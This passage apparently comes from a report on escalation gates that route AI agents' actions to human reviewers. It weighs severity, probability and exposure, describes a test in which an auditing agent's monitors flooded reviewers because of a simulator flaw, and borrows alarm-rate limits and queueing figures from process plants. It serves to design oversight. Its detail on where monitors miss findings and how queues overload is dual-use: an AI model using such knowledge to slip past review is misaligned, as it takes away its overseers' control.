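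| Loosens a setting that 40 agents share | 10 | 2% | 40 | 8 |
| Repeats a failed build | 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |

A gate that sends a person every action with a severity of at least 100 would send the clean-up every night and miss the shared setting. A gate that used only probability would send the failed build first. A gate that sends every action with an expected harm above 1, the cost of one false alarm, would send the upload and the shared setting. This is the earlier cost-based cut-off, with exposure included in the cost of a miss.

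The product of the factors is only as accurate as the estimates, and probability is the hardest to estimate for a new kind of anomaly. Severity is easier to judge in advance because a team usually knows which actions it could not undo. A reasonable compromise is to send irreversible actions to a person even when they seem unlikely to go wrong, as long as there are few of them.

The system that Boston and colleagues tested chose which findings to escalate by severity alone. They ran an unfinished auditing agent 220 times on invented company documents, and their monitors produced 10,453 findings. The triage rules sent 243 of these to people and left the other 98% to automatic tracking. In effect, a finding's severity depended only on which monitor had raised it.

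Of the 243 findings that reached people, 220 came from a flaw in the test. The simulator had counted hidden files as documents, so one monitor reported missing documents in every run. Without that monitor, people would have received 23 findings out of 10,233. The documents in 100 of the runs also contained planted errors, but the monitors could not tell these runs from clean ones because faults in the agent's own design obscured the difference. The test therefore shows that severity rules can shorten a queue, but it can't show whether the right findings reach a person.

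### Alarm limits in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries have long had to decide how many alarms one operator can handle. The best-known guidance is *Alarm Systems* (2024), Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), now in its fourth edition. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the 1999 guidelines set a goal of less than one alarm every ten minutes, with two considered manageable and five probably too many. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, uses similar values.

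*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, explains the basis for the target. An operator is expected to need about ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant respond. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, which the operator can't manage effectively.

Experiments suggest that people can handle alarms at a much higher rate than the usual target of one every ten minutes. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes a test of more than 30 students trained on a pipeline simulator. Control Design's *How to Build a Better Operator* reports that performance was flat from one to ten alarms every ten minutes. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, reports a severe drop between ten and twenty. The 2015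 journal article of the same title recommends no more than one alarm a minute, ten times the usual target.

The students worked for only ten minutes at a time, though, and later runs lasted only an hour. The results measure how fast people can respond for a short time, so a company planning for a full working day should prefer the lower figure.

Few plants meet the recommended target of 144 alarms a day. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) reports actual averages of 900 to 2,000, depending on the industry. It also describes the 1998 explosions at an Australian gas plant, which killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day, only two or three times the recommended number, and routinely ignored alarms. Investigators found other failings too, so the case does not prove that the alarm rate caused the accident.

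Severity labels can lose their value in the same way. The guidance recommends giving about 5% of alarms the highest priority, but in the plants the Energy Institute describes, the share was 35%. If a third of an agent's requests are labeled "critical", a reviewer can't use the label to decide what to read first.

The escalation threshold should be based on how long one escalation takes to review, so that reviewers have time for all of them. The industrial target for alarms follows the same reasoning, but its number should not be applied directly to AI agents, because reading a log record usually takes less time than correcting a fault in a refinery. If five people share the example fleet's 200 alerts, each gets one every 12 minutes of an eight-hour day, which is within the industrial target. A single reviewer would get one about every two and a half minutes.

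A live gate also needs a reviewer with spare time between requests. If each review takes ten minutes and a request arrives every ten minutes on average, the reviewer is always busy, and any cluster of requests creates a backlog that may never clear. If requests arrive at random and each review takes exactly ten minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait before review of 5 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 20 minutes at 80% and 45 minutes at 90%. Developers whose agents wait that long will be tempted to switch the gate off.
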